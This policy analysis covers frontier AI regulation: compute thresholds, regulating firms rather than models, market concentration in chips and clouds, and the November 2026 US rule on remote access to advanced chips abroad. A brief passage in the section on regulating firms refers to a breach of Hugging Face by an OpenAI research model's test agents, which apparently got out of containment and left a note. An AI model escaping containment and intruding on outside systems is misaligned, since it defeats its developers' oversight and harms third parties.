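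These problems also affect the cloud layer, because proposed customer checks usually rely on compute thresholds too. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required checks only on customers who used enough compute to train a model it covered. If developers can build dangerous models with less compute, they can avoid triggering such checks.

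### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The laws would apply to companies above a threshold, such as a set amount of annual spending on AI research and development. Those companies would have duties for all of their risky activities, including security, testing and the internal use of unreleased models. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office, and it doesn't represent government policy.

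A threshold based on a company's spending avoids much of the trouble with counting training operations. OpenAI would have been covered in 2025 whether GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5 or less. Chips and researchers are expensive, so a company would find it hard to keep its spending low while building frontier models. Its accountants have to add up that spending anyway.

A spending test could miss a small firm that distilled a dangerous model cheaply, so it suits the risks from leading developers better than those from imitators. It also doesn't show which of a company's many models a regulator should examine first. Regulators could still use compute as one of several clues for that choice, without using it to decide whether the law applies.

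The state laws already do this in part, since most of their duties depend on a company's revenue. But those duties apply only if the developer has also trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell would escape them because it would have little revenue, however large its models. A rich company whose best models stayed just under 10^26 operations would also escape. A test based on spending would probably cover both.

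A rule on firms would also apply earlier than a rule on models. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of the research model behind the Hugging Face breach, so outsiders can't tell whether it had passed 10^26 operations by May 12, when the first agent left its note. A duty on the company to contain its test agents would have applied that day regardless of the model's training compute.

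## How many firms each layer would require regulating

The number of firms matters because a regulator can get to know ten companies well but can only spot-check a thousand. A handful of firms accounts for most frontier AI activity at every layer, but a rule has to cover more firms if it must also reach the less prominent ones that someone with bad intentions would choose.

### Chip makers and their customers

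A rule on making the most advanced AI chips would mainly have to bind TSMC. The UN board puts the company's share of these chips at about 90%, and according to Tom's Hardware, no other contract manufacturer has competitive volume in the processes behind Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. TSMC's share is smaller when other chips are counted. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) gives it 75% of contract chipmaking of all kinds, with Samsung at 6% and China's SMIC at 5%. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects 44% for 2026 on a broader definition that includes companies manufacturing their own designs.

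Chip design is less concentrated than Nvidia's 90% share of data-center GPUs suggests, because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which aren't GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google's chips, called TPUs, provide about three quarters of the AI computing power Google owns. Amazon's Trainium2 chips account for roughly half the power capacity that Anthropic rents. Google and Amazon mostly keep these chips and rent out time on them, so a rule on chip sales would miss them, but a rule on TSMC, which manufactures chips for both companies, would cover them.

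AI chips have many more buyers than makers. According to Epoch AI, four or five customers brought in about half of Nvidia's data-center revenue between 2024 and 2026. The other half came from everyone else, and any buyer can resell. Nvidia does learn of some users it never sold to. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, it says "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI. A company that got 500 chips from a reseller would not stand out in Nvidia's revenue.

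### Large clouds and everyone else

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures measure ownership rather than share of the rental market. Meta uses its chips almost entirely for itself, and Google's parent company has said that only about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. The owners of the remaining 29% include CoreWeave and Nebius, which specialize in renting out GPUs. CoreWeave is one of OpenAI's main providers, and both companies have signed large contracts with Meta.

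The 29% of computing power held outside the five largest owners is equivalent to about 6 million Nvidia H100s. This follows from Epoch's estimate that Meta holds the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s, roughly a tenth of the world total, which implies a total of somewhat over 20 million. By Heim and Egan's figures, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 48,000 H100s for 60 days, or less than a quarter of one percent of the world's stock. A rule that covered only the five largest owners would miss any customer who obtained 48,000 chips elsewhere for 60 days, or 12,000 for eight months.

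A regulator could avoid this by covering every provider that can offer a linked cluster above a certain size, whatever its market share. The number of firms would still be manageable. The six million chips outside the big five would make at most 125 clusters of 48,000, so no more than about 125 other firms could own one. The real number is probably far lower, because some of those firms own hundreds of thousands of chips and many others own only a few hundred. Heim and colleagues also observe that far fewer providers can handle frontier AI than there are banks that already have to check their customers.

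### Developers, and the models they release

The number of developers depends on a law's compute threshold, and the number of models rises every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives forecasts for each year. The counts in the table are cumulative, and the brackets show the range that the forecasters are 90% confident contains the true number.

| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
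|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecasters assumed that total AI computing power would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They allocated 40% of it to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of all training compute, so most of the new compute in the forecast also goes to very large models.

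Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar number from the cost of the largest training run. It forecast around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, or about 10 if investment stalled and 80 if it boomed. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate datasets. Epoch also counts a model and its developer's later post-trained versions as one, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

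By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25, about halfway between the forecast's 23 for the end of 2024 and its 45 for the end of 2025. At 10^26 the forecast looks high. Epoch's estimates put only two models above that threshold, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while the forecast expected seven by December. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), an October law firm briefing, also reports that few companies had publicly disclosed passing 10^26.

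The check is rough because developers often publish nothing about their training compute. Epoch then estimates it from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates at 6.4 × 10^25, above the 10^26 threshold and Claude Opus 4 below it. That is a large uncertainty for a count of two. A regulator looking for an unreported model would have to work with similar estimates.

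The 33 models came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. At that ratio, 165 models in 2028 would mean about 60 developers, which is probably too high because the same companies will keep adding models to the cumulative total. Having fewer firms than models to regulate is another advantage of putting duties on the firm, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

A lower threshold covers many more companies. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 developers that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The duty to publish a summary applies to general-purpose models well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The full number of developers covered is higher, because the requests did not go to those that had already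 complied or were discussing compliance informally.

Regulators could keep their workload steady by tying the threshold to the largest model trained so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that about 15 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the record, with no upward trend through 2028. But a model doesn't become less dangerous when someone trains a bigger one. If the threshold were a tenth of the record and the record were 10^27 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would be covered. Once the record reached 10^28, a new model of the same size would not be, though it could do just as much harm. Regulators worried about a particular dangerous ability are therefore better off with a fixed threshold, while a moving one suits those who want to watch the leaders.

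### Sellers of access

Most developers of leading models also sell access to them, so the API layer adds few firms. The important additions are the cloud companies that resell other firms' models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude, and Epoch AI estimates that they brought in about 20% to 25% of the revenue from its use in 2025. A duty to monitor misuse that applied only to Anthropic's own service would not cover use through those companies. Adding Amazon and Microsoft to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI brings the total to seven firms.

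Below those seven, the count is open-ended. Any company with an API account can build a chatbot on someone else's model and sell it to the public. The API provider still receives the text, but the chatbot company knows who the users are. Regulating every such company would be impractical, so a rule would more plausibly require the seven to know which of their customers resell access to their models.

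### Firms that fill several layers

Adding up the counts for the four layers would count some firms more than once. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out data centers, trains Gemini and sells access to Claude. Ten companies cover most frontier AI activity outside China across all four layers: TSMC, Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

The overlap makes the list shorter, but it removes one of the main attractions of regulating cloud providers, which is that they can check what developers report. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of the leading American developers was using at the end of 2025. (SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.)

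| Developer | Computing power, in H100s | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta's own |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent company's |

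OpenAI and Anthropic used about 2.9 million of the total 6.1 million, so about 48% of these developers' computing power was rented. The share would be about 30% if OpenAI and Anthropic were at the bottom of their ranges and the other three at the top, and about 64% in the opposite case.

These figures cover all uses of AI, and training may divide differently. But OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training in 2025, and Anthropic spent more than half its computing budget on them. Epoch's much weaker evidence suggests that Google DeepMind used about a million H100s for them, or just under two thirds of its computing power. Since the proportions are similar, probably about half of frontier training in the United States happens on rented chips. For the other half, regulators would have no independent cloud provider through which to oversee the developer.

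Heim and colleagues want the duties on cloud providers to apply to any company that supplies itself with compute on a large scale, so that a technology company can't escape them by calling its use internal or by not listing itself as a customer. Google would have to keep the same records about Google DeepMind as about Anthropic, which rents compute from it. This closes the legal gap, but Google would still be reporting on itself, so a regulator would need outside inspections as well as those records to investigate anything.

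Cloud providers aren't always neutral monitors of their customers. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and, since 2026, from SpaceX, and both have AI laboratories that compete with it. Such a provider may have a motive to report a customer too readily, or to study the customer's power readings for hints about how it trains its models. Any rule that requires providers to monitor customers more closely should also forbid them to share the readings with their own AI staff.

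The rented share of computing power could rise or fall. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own computing power, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Meanwhile, Google has begun renting from SpaceX, and Meta has begun renting from several cloud companies.

### Cheaper supervision, deeper dependence

Regulation costs less when a few firms dominate the cloud market. Each large provider serves several AI developers and already knows which customers use enough compute to matter, so a regulator can find most frontier developers by asking a few firms. But those firms' customers pay higher prices because there is less competition, and a regulator that depends on the firms may come to see their dominance as useful.

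The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* sets out the competition complaint against the big cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two thirds of the $600 billion market for cloud computing of all kinds. Moving data in is free, but moving it out can cost thousands of dollars. The big providers also design chips, sell their own models and invest in the developers that rent from them. The US Federal Trade Commission found that when chips were scarce, they had put large companies they had invested in ahead of smaller startups. One of Vanderbilt's examples, that Amazon's Bedrock service didn't offer OpenAI's leading models, is out of date now that Bedrock sells Astra. Such resale gives customers more choice of models but doesn't make leaving Amazon cheaper.

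New duties could make the market more concentrated if small providers can't afford them. Heim and colleagues expect a limited effect because their proposal covers only providers that can support very large AI workloads, and only customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Renting out 48,000 H100s for 60 days brings in about $90 million at $1.30 per chip-hour, a price that Epoch cites for long contracts in 2025. A provider with a contract of that size can pay for a compliance team. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal had no such size limit and would have been much harder on newcomers.

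Punishing a dominant provider is a more serious problem. Businesses, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure depend on these three clouds, so no government could credibly threaten to close one for poor reporting. A regulator would have to rely on fines, criminal charges against individuals, or a ban on hosting large training runs that left the rest of the provider's business alone. The ban seems the most useful because it is proportionate and a government could carry it out.

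Vanderbilt's proposal combines know-your-customer checks with structural separation, which would stop a cloud provider from owning businesses that compete with its customers. If the separation extended to AI models, it would also help oversight, because Google DeepMind would have to rent computing power from a company with no stake in its success. This would be expensive. Epoch roughly estimates that Google DeepMind pays less than half as much for its computing power as it would for rented Nvidia chips, partly because no outside cloud company takes a profit.

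Separation wouldn't make the provider fully independent either. CoreWeave doesn't develop frontier models, so it has no laboratory of its own to protect. But its accounts show that its two largest customers, which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft and OpenAI, supplied 45% and 20% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. It could lose a large part of its business by reporting either one to a regulator.

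## How far rules on chips and cloud services reach abroad

A Malaysian company that rents out chips in Malaysia is subject to Malaysian law, and the United States has no general power to decide whom it serves. But an advanced AI chip can remain subject to US export law wherever it goes, even if it has never been in the United States. The US government can use this law to influence foreign cloud providers, and it began doing so on a large scale in November 2026.

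### Following a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US export control system. Goods "subject to" its regulations include American products anywhere in the world. The foreign direct product rule adds certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology.

Suppose TSMC makes an Nvidia chip in Taiwan and the chip ends up in Malaysia. US law follows it in five steps:

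1. TSMC makes the chip. The chip becomes subject to US rules if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. TSMC's factories rely on American tools, so the plant test can cover a chip even if its designer is not American.
2. The chip's performance determines its category. The most powerful AI chips fall into category 3A090, which has the strictest license requirements.
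3. A manufacturer puts the chip into a server, perhaps in a third country. National Law Review (2026) explains that the chip stays subject to US rules after it becomes part of a foreign-made board or server.
4. A seller ships the server to Malaysia. The US regulations call this a "reexport" and can require a license for it, although the shipment never touches the United States.
5. The Malaysian buyer sells the server to another company in Malaysia. This is an "in-country transfer", which can also need a US license.

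Whether a particular step needs a license depends on the destination, the buyer and the use. The foreign direct product rule used to cover advanced chips only if they were going to certain countries, or to companies headquartered in certain countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide, extended it to every destination. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the plan, and formally repealed most of it in November 2026. But it kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Without that reach, the controls on foreign data centers described below would have large gaps, because TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan.

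Enforcing US law abroad is harder than extending it there. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, Commerce agents and Singapore's law enforcement jointly carried out on-site checks of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China. The US agents would have had no right to enter by themselves. The US government's main threat is to cut off future supplies, for example by putting a foreign company on the Entity List. That threat works as long as data center operators value access to Nvidia's next chips more than business from restricted customers.

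### Why renting was outside the rules

Export controls apply when something moves to a foreign person or country. A customer who rents chips sends in a program and gets back the results, while the chips stay where they are. The Bureau concluded in 2009 that providing computing power this way was not subject to its regulations, and repeated this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau reasoned that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

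After the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the rankings of importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips were probably smuggled onward, but companies could also install them and rent them to Chinese customers, which appeared to be legal.

The US government has tried three ways of dealing with this. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal. President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis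 for the reporting requirement. The identity checks rested on a separate order that Trump had signed in 2021.

The proposal would have applied to American companies and to companies that resell their services. It would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips.

On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau control remote access to an item in the same way as its export and would allow penalties for violations. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) lists two Republicans and two Democrats as sponsors of the Senate version. The bill had not become law by November 18, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

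The Bureau's interim final rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it was published. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and the rule applies while the government considers those comments.

### What triggers a license

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to or for a restricted company. A restricted company is one whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is the main target. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

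Whether a company is restricted depends more on where it is headquartered than on where it operates, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is restricted even if it rents chips in Germany. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restricted group as also including anyone located in or controlled from one of these countries. The Bureau's summary does not go that far for the license requirement. However, the Bureau does expect data centers to look for direct or indirect ownership and control when they check their customers, so a Chinese-controlled company headquartered elsewhere should at least come up in the checks.

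A large amount means more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the sum for all the chips in a group. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. The examples below assume that a Chinese company rents H100s and that nobody has obtained a license. They ignore the separate licenses for shipping chips to particular countries.

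| What the Chinese company rents | Result |
|---|---|
| 500 of the 10,000 chips in a Malaysian data center | 7.9 million TPP, so no license needed |
| 800 of the same 10,000 chips | 12.7 million TPP, so a license is needed |
| 400 chips in Malaysia and 400 in a linked data center in Thailand | 12.7 million TPP in total, so a license is needed |
| 600 of the 1,000 chips in a small data center | Below the threshold, but the Bureau says an older rule applies because the customer uses more than half |
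| 800 chips in Malaysia, only for recommending products to shoppers | No license needed, but the supplier must file a report |
| 800 chips in Virginia | Outside the rule |

Linked data centers are sites connected by physical or digital networks so they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings that work together. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing power for restricted customers separate from everyone else's.

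The counting is less clear when there are several customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same data center, each is at 6.3 million TPP, but together they are above 12 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule is unclear on whether an operator has to add them together. A cautious operator would, so small customers could use up each other's allowance.

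### How much computing that is

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds at different lengths comparable. TPP also specifies which peak speed to use, which compute accounting does not.

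Dividing the threshold by 16 gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds. At the 35% utilization used in the earlier compute accounting example, a customer at the threshold could therefore perform:

7.5 × 10^17 × 31.5 million × 0.35 ≈ 8.3 × 10^24 operations a year

That is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The customer would need about fourteen and a half months to reach it and about twelve years to reach California's 10^26. A customer that stays below the rule's limit on the rate of computing can still cross the EU and California thresholds, which apply to total computing, by running for long enough.

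The US threshold would not stop a patient developer from training a useful model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A customer renting 757 H100s all year would have 6.6 million chip-hours, enough for two such runs but far less than frontier developers use.

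WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", and it is low by most comparisons. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies ship a customer 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. In May 2025 the Bureau told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, but 95 eight-chip servers are now enough to exceed the threshold, and they draw about one megawatt before cooling. Renting 758 H100s, roughly the threshold amount, for a year costs about $8.6 million at $1.30 per chip-hour, while Egan and Heim designed their know-your-customer proposal for rentals worth tens of millions.

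It also takes fewer chips to exceed the threshold with each new generation. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips exceed it, as do 223 of the newer B300s.

A low threshold makes more sense if the concern is running models as well as training them. The government gives both as reasons, and running a single copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips. But a threshold this low will also cover many ordinary commercial customers, so much depends on the Bureau's case-by-case decisions on their applications. Selling the same chips to a Chinese company normally faces a presumption of denial, except for some less powerful chips, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Bureau can therefore allow renting where it would normally refuse a sale.

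### Checking the customer's customer

Chip sellers don't normally learn who uses their chips, so the rule makes them get information from the data center about how it checks its customers. They must get enough information, and be able to show it to the government, including whether the data center checks for ownership or control by people or companies in restricted countries.

The Bureau applies the requirement through its definition of "knowledge", which includes being aware that something is highly probable. If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, and the seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping. A seller gains nothing by not asking, which sensibly counters the incentive for cloud companies and banks to be careless about large customers.

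The checks extend beyond the data center's direct customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the government's explanation that the rule also applies if a customer from an unrestricted country trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or provides models to it. For example, a French company might rent 800 H100s in Malaysia and use them all to train a model for a firm in Shanghai that has no contract with the data center.

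Providing models is harder to assess. If the French company instead sells access to its own model, and one of its thousand customers is Chinese, it is providing a model to a restricted company. It matters a great deal whether the data center should count all 800 chips or only the tiny share that answers the Chinese customer's requests. The data center can't measure that share because only the French company sees the requests, so a chip rule based on it would depend on information from the API layer.

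The duties also continue after the sale. If a data center that started with permitted customers later rents more than the threshold amount to a restricted company, the Bureau treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, even if the chips don't move. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn recipients about this rule. Katten advises data centers to write contracts that ban restricted use and resale and let them audit customers and cut them off. An operator in Germany with such a contract would be enforcing a US rule through a private agreement, whether or not the German government agreed with the rule.

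Using foreign-made servers doesn't avoid the export controls either. US law normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American content, under its *de minimis* rules, but here the exemption doesn't apply to anyone who knows the product will go to a forbidden use.

### Recommendation systems

The rule exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks videos on a social media site or products in an online shop. The supplier must report the arrangement to the Bureau, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made.

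The exemption excludes systems that generate new content. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of chips in Malaysia without a license to decide which shoes to show each shopper, but it would need a license to generate the shoe descriptions on the same chips. A customer with that many chips could easily do both. Telling training from inference wouldn't help the cloud provider, because both uses are inference. The provider will probably have to rely heavily on the customer's word about how it uses the chips.

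Katten also found an inconsistency in the rule. The exemption has no time limit, but according to the introduction, operators serving recommendation systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license. The firm recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Existing customers and the 90-day limit

Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a license within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at February 17, 2027, and stresses that an operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for one. An operator that applies in December and is still waiting on February 18 would have to choose between cutting off its customer and risking its future supply of chips.

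The rule doesn't define a significant volume. WilmerHale and A&O Shearman think it probably means more than 12 million TPP, which would match the rest of the rule.

### Licenses for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The government chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips might be sent on to forbidden buyers. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The Bureau will consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with the United States, so the licenses also put pressure on governments.

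Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, don't need one of these licenses if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports name the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. This is a limited version of the chip registry that Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in these countries, since Amazon can expand in Malaysia without a license while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait. But WilmerHale notes that the data center controls have no exception for American operators abroad, so Amazon would need a license to rent 800 H100s in its Malaysian data center to a Chinese company, just as a local operator would.

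The rule also tightens controls on foreign chip factories. A Chinese company that can't buy or rent advanced chips might design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. The factory now has fewer ways to show that such a chip falls outside the controls. Holland & Knight points out that the change also affects chip designers in friendly countries that aren't on the approved lists, notably Israel, and may disrupt their work immediately.

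### Data centers inside the United States

The license requirement probably doesn't apply to chips in American data centers. The Bureau's summary refers to "overseas data centers", although another passage covers data centers "wherever located". National Law Review bases its conclusion on the definitions. A license is needed only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and an in-country transfer happens within a foreign country. Nvidia's delivery of a chip to Virginia is none of these. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) also describes the control as applying to operators of data centers outside the United States.

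Oddly, a Chinese company that needs a license to rent 800 H100s in Malaysia can apparently rent 800 in Virginia without one, unless sanctions or some other restriction applies to that company. There is a case for treating the two differently, because US authorities can get a court order for an American provider's records, inspect the site and shut down the account, none of which they can easily do in Malaysia. But these powers help only if American providers know who their customers are, which the 2024 proposal was meant to ensure. The Remote Access Security Act would probably close the gap more directly, because it would regulate access to a chip whether or not the chip had been exported.

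### Controlling clouds through their chips

Unlike the 2024 proposal, which would have regulated cloud companies because they were American, the November 2026 rule regulates them because of the chips in their data centers. An Emirati, Malaysian or German provider can come under it by buying Nvidia chips, even if it has no office or customers in the United States.

The rule gives a government much wider reach than regulating its own cloud companies would, and it combines information from chip sellers and data centers. But it depends on the data center's operator remaining honest after delivery. If the operator isn't honest, the Bureau may never find out, and if it does, its remedy is to stop the next shipment.

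The Bureau had used chip licenses to control remote access at least once before November 2026. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) made licenses for certain chip exports to China conditional on the recipient checking its customers and preventing unauthorized remote access. That condition is conventional, since the Bureau can refuse the export if it doesn't like the terms. The November rule goes further because it also applies to chips that companies bought without such a condition.

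### Does the Bureau have the power?

The Bureau gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. WilmerHale doubts that the Act authorizes every part of the rule. The Bureau had maintained for years that renting out computing power wasn't subject to its regulations. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed a new law to control remote access. The Bureau has now acted even though Congress hasn't passed that law.

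The government answers that it still regulates chips. It describes the rule as a "logical extension" of existing controls, since companies already needed a license to send advanced chips to restricted companies. Renting the same chips lets those companies train or run models that could help with weapons, spying and cyberattacks, so the danger is the same wherever the chips are. In this view, the license covers moving the chip or changing its use, not renting it out.

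The argument is strongest for new shipments. Export controls have long depended on what the buyer will do with a product, and requiring a license for a chip that will serve a Chinese customer fits that practice. There is also a good case that renting chips to a new tenant after export counts as a transfer. The regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, and a new tenant arguably changes both.

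The 90-day limit is harder to defend. If a Malaysian data center has been renting the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2024, it is difficult to see what would count as a transfer. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition these licenses would lift. The warning about future export restrictions suggests that the Bureau would punish an operator by refusing it new chips rather than by accusing it of breaking the law.

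Since 2023 the Bureau's regulations have required a license to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. The Bureau now says this requirement always applied when the Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the data center's computing power. It urges companies that violated the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the claim about earlier deployments "contestable". National Law Review treats it as a retroactive ban on a business that many companies in China and Southeast Asia believed was legal.

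The Bureau's earlier opinions gave those companies good reason to believe it. An operator that reports itself would admit to a violation that a court might decide never happened, but staying silent risks a larger penalty if the Bureau is right. Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer before reporting anything.

These questions may take a long time to settle. The 2018 Act exempts the Bureau's export control decisions from much of the ordinary law on challenging government agencies in court, so a company might have to wait until the government accuses it of a violation and then challenge the rule in its defense. Few foreign data center operators will want to be the test case when they need the Bureau's permission to buy more chips. The rule could therefore change how the industry behaves even if parts of it are unlawful.

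### Reactions

The rule also exposed disagreement within the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for a bureau to announce about its own rule. The Korea Times reported that the Treasury Secretary had accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to protect relations with China. The Bureau announced the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping.

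John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called the rule an important step and said that China had exploited the gaps in export controls for years (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The governments of the countries that now need licenses were already under pressure over Megaspeed. Shortly before the rule came out, Singapore confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through its territory to Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry welcomed investment in data centers but said the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". That statement was about diverted chips. Malaysia may take a different view of legal rentals, which bring it data centers and customers without breaking any Malaysian law.

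Data center operators' immediate problem is their existing customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that current contracts may not entitle an operator to ask who its customers' customers are, and advises companies to estimate the revenue they could lose if they have to interrupt services. An operator in Johor with a large Chinese tenant could apply for a license, limit the tenant to 757 H100s or end the contract. Limiting the tenant would be the quickest way to comply, but the operator would then have to find another renter for the other chips.

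## How far rules on developers and models reach abroad

US chip rules reach a Malaysian data center because its operator wants American chips, while rules on developers usually reach abroad because the developer wants customers in the country or bloc that made the rules. The European Union's AI Act is the main example. It applies to OpenAI because OpenAI sells its models in Europe, and it would apply even if the company had no European office.

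### Whom the AI Act covers

Under *Article 2* (amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, free or paid, by any method, so API access for one customer in Lyon is enough.

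A separate provision covers AI systems, the products that companies build from models. A foreign company has duties if people in the EU use its system's output, even when the system runs elsewhere. For example, a Brazilian company might use AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Lisbon. The provision mentions systems but not models, so it would not by itself put duties on the developer of the underlying model.

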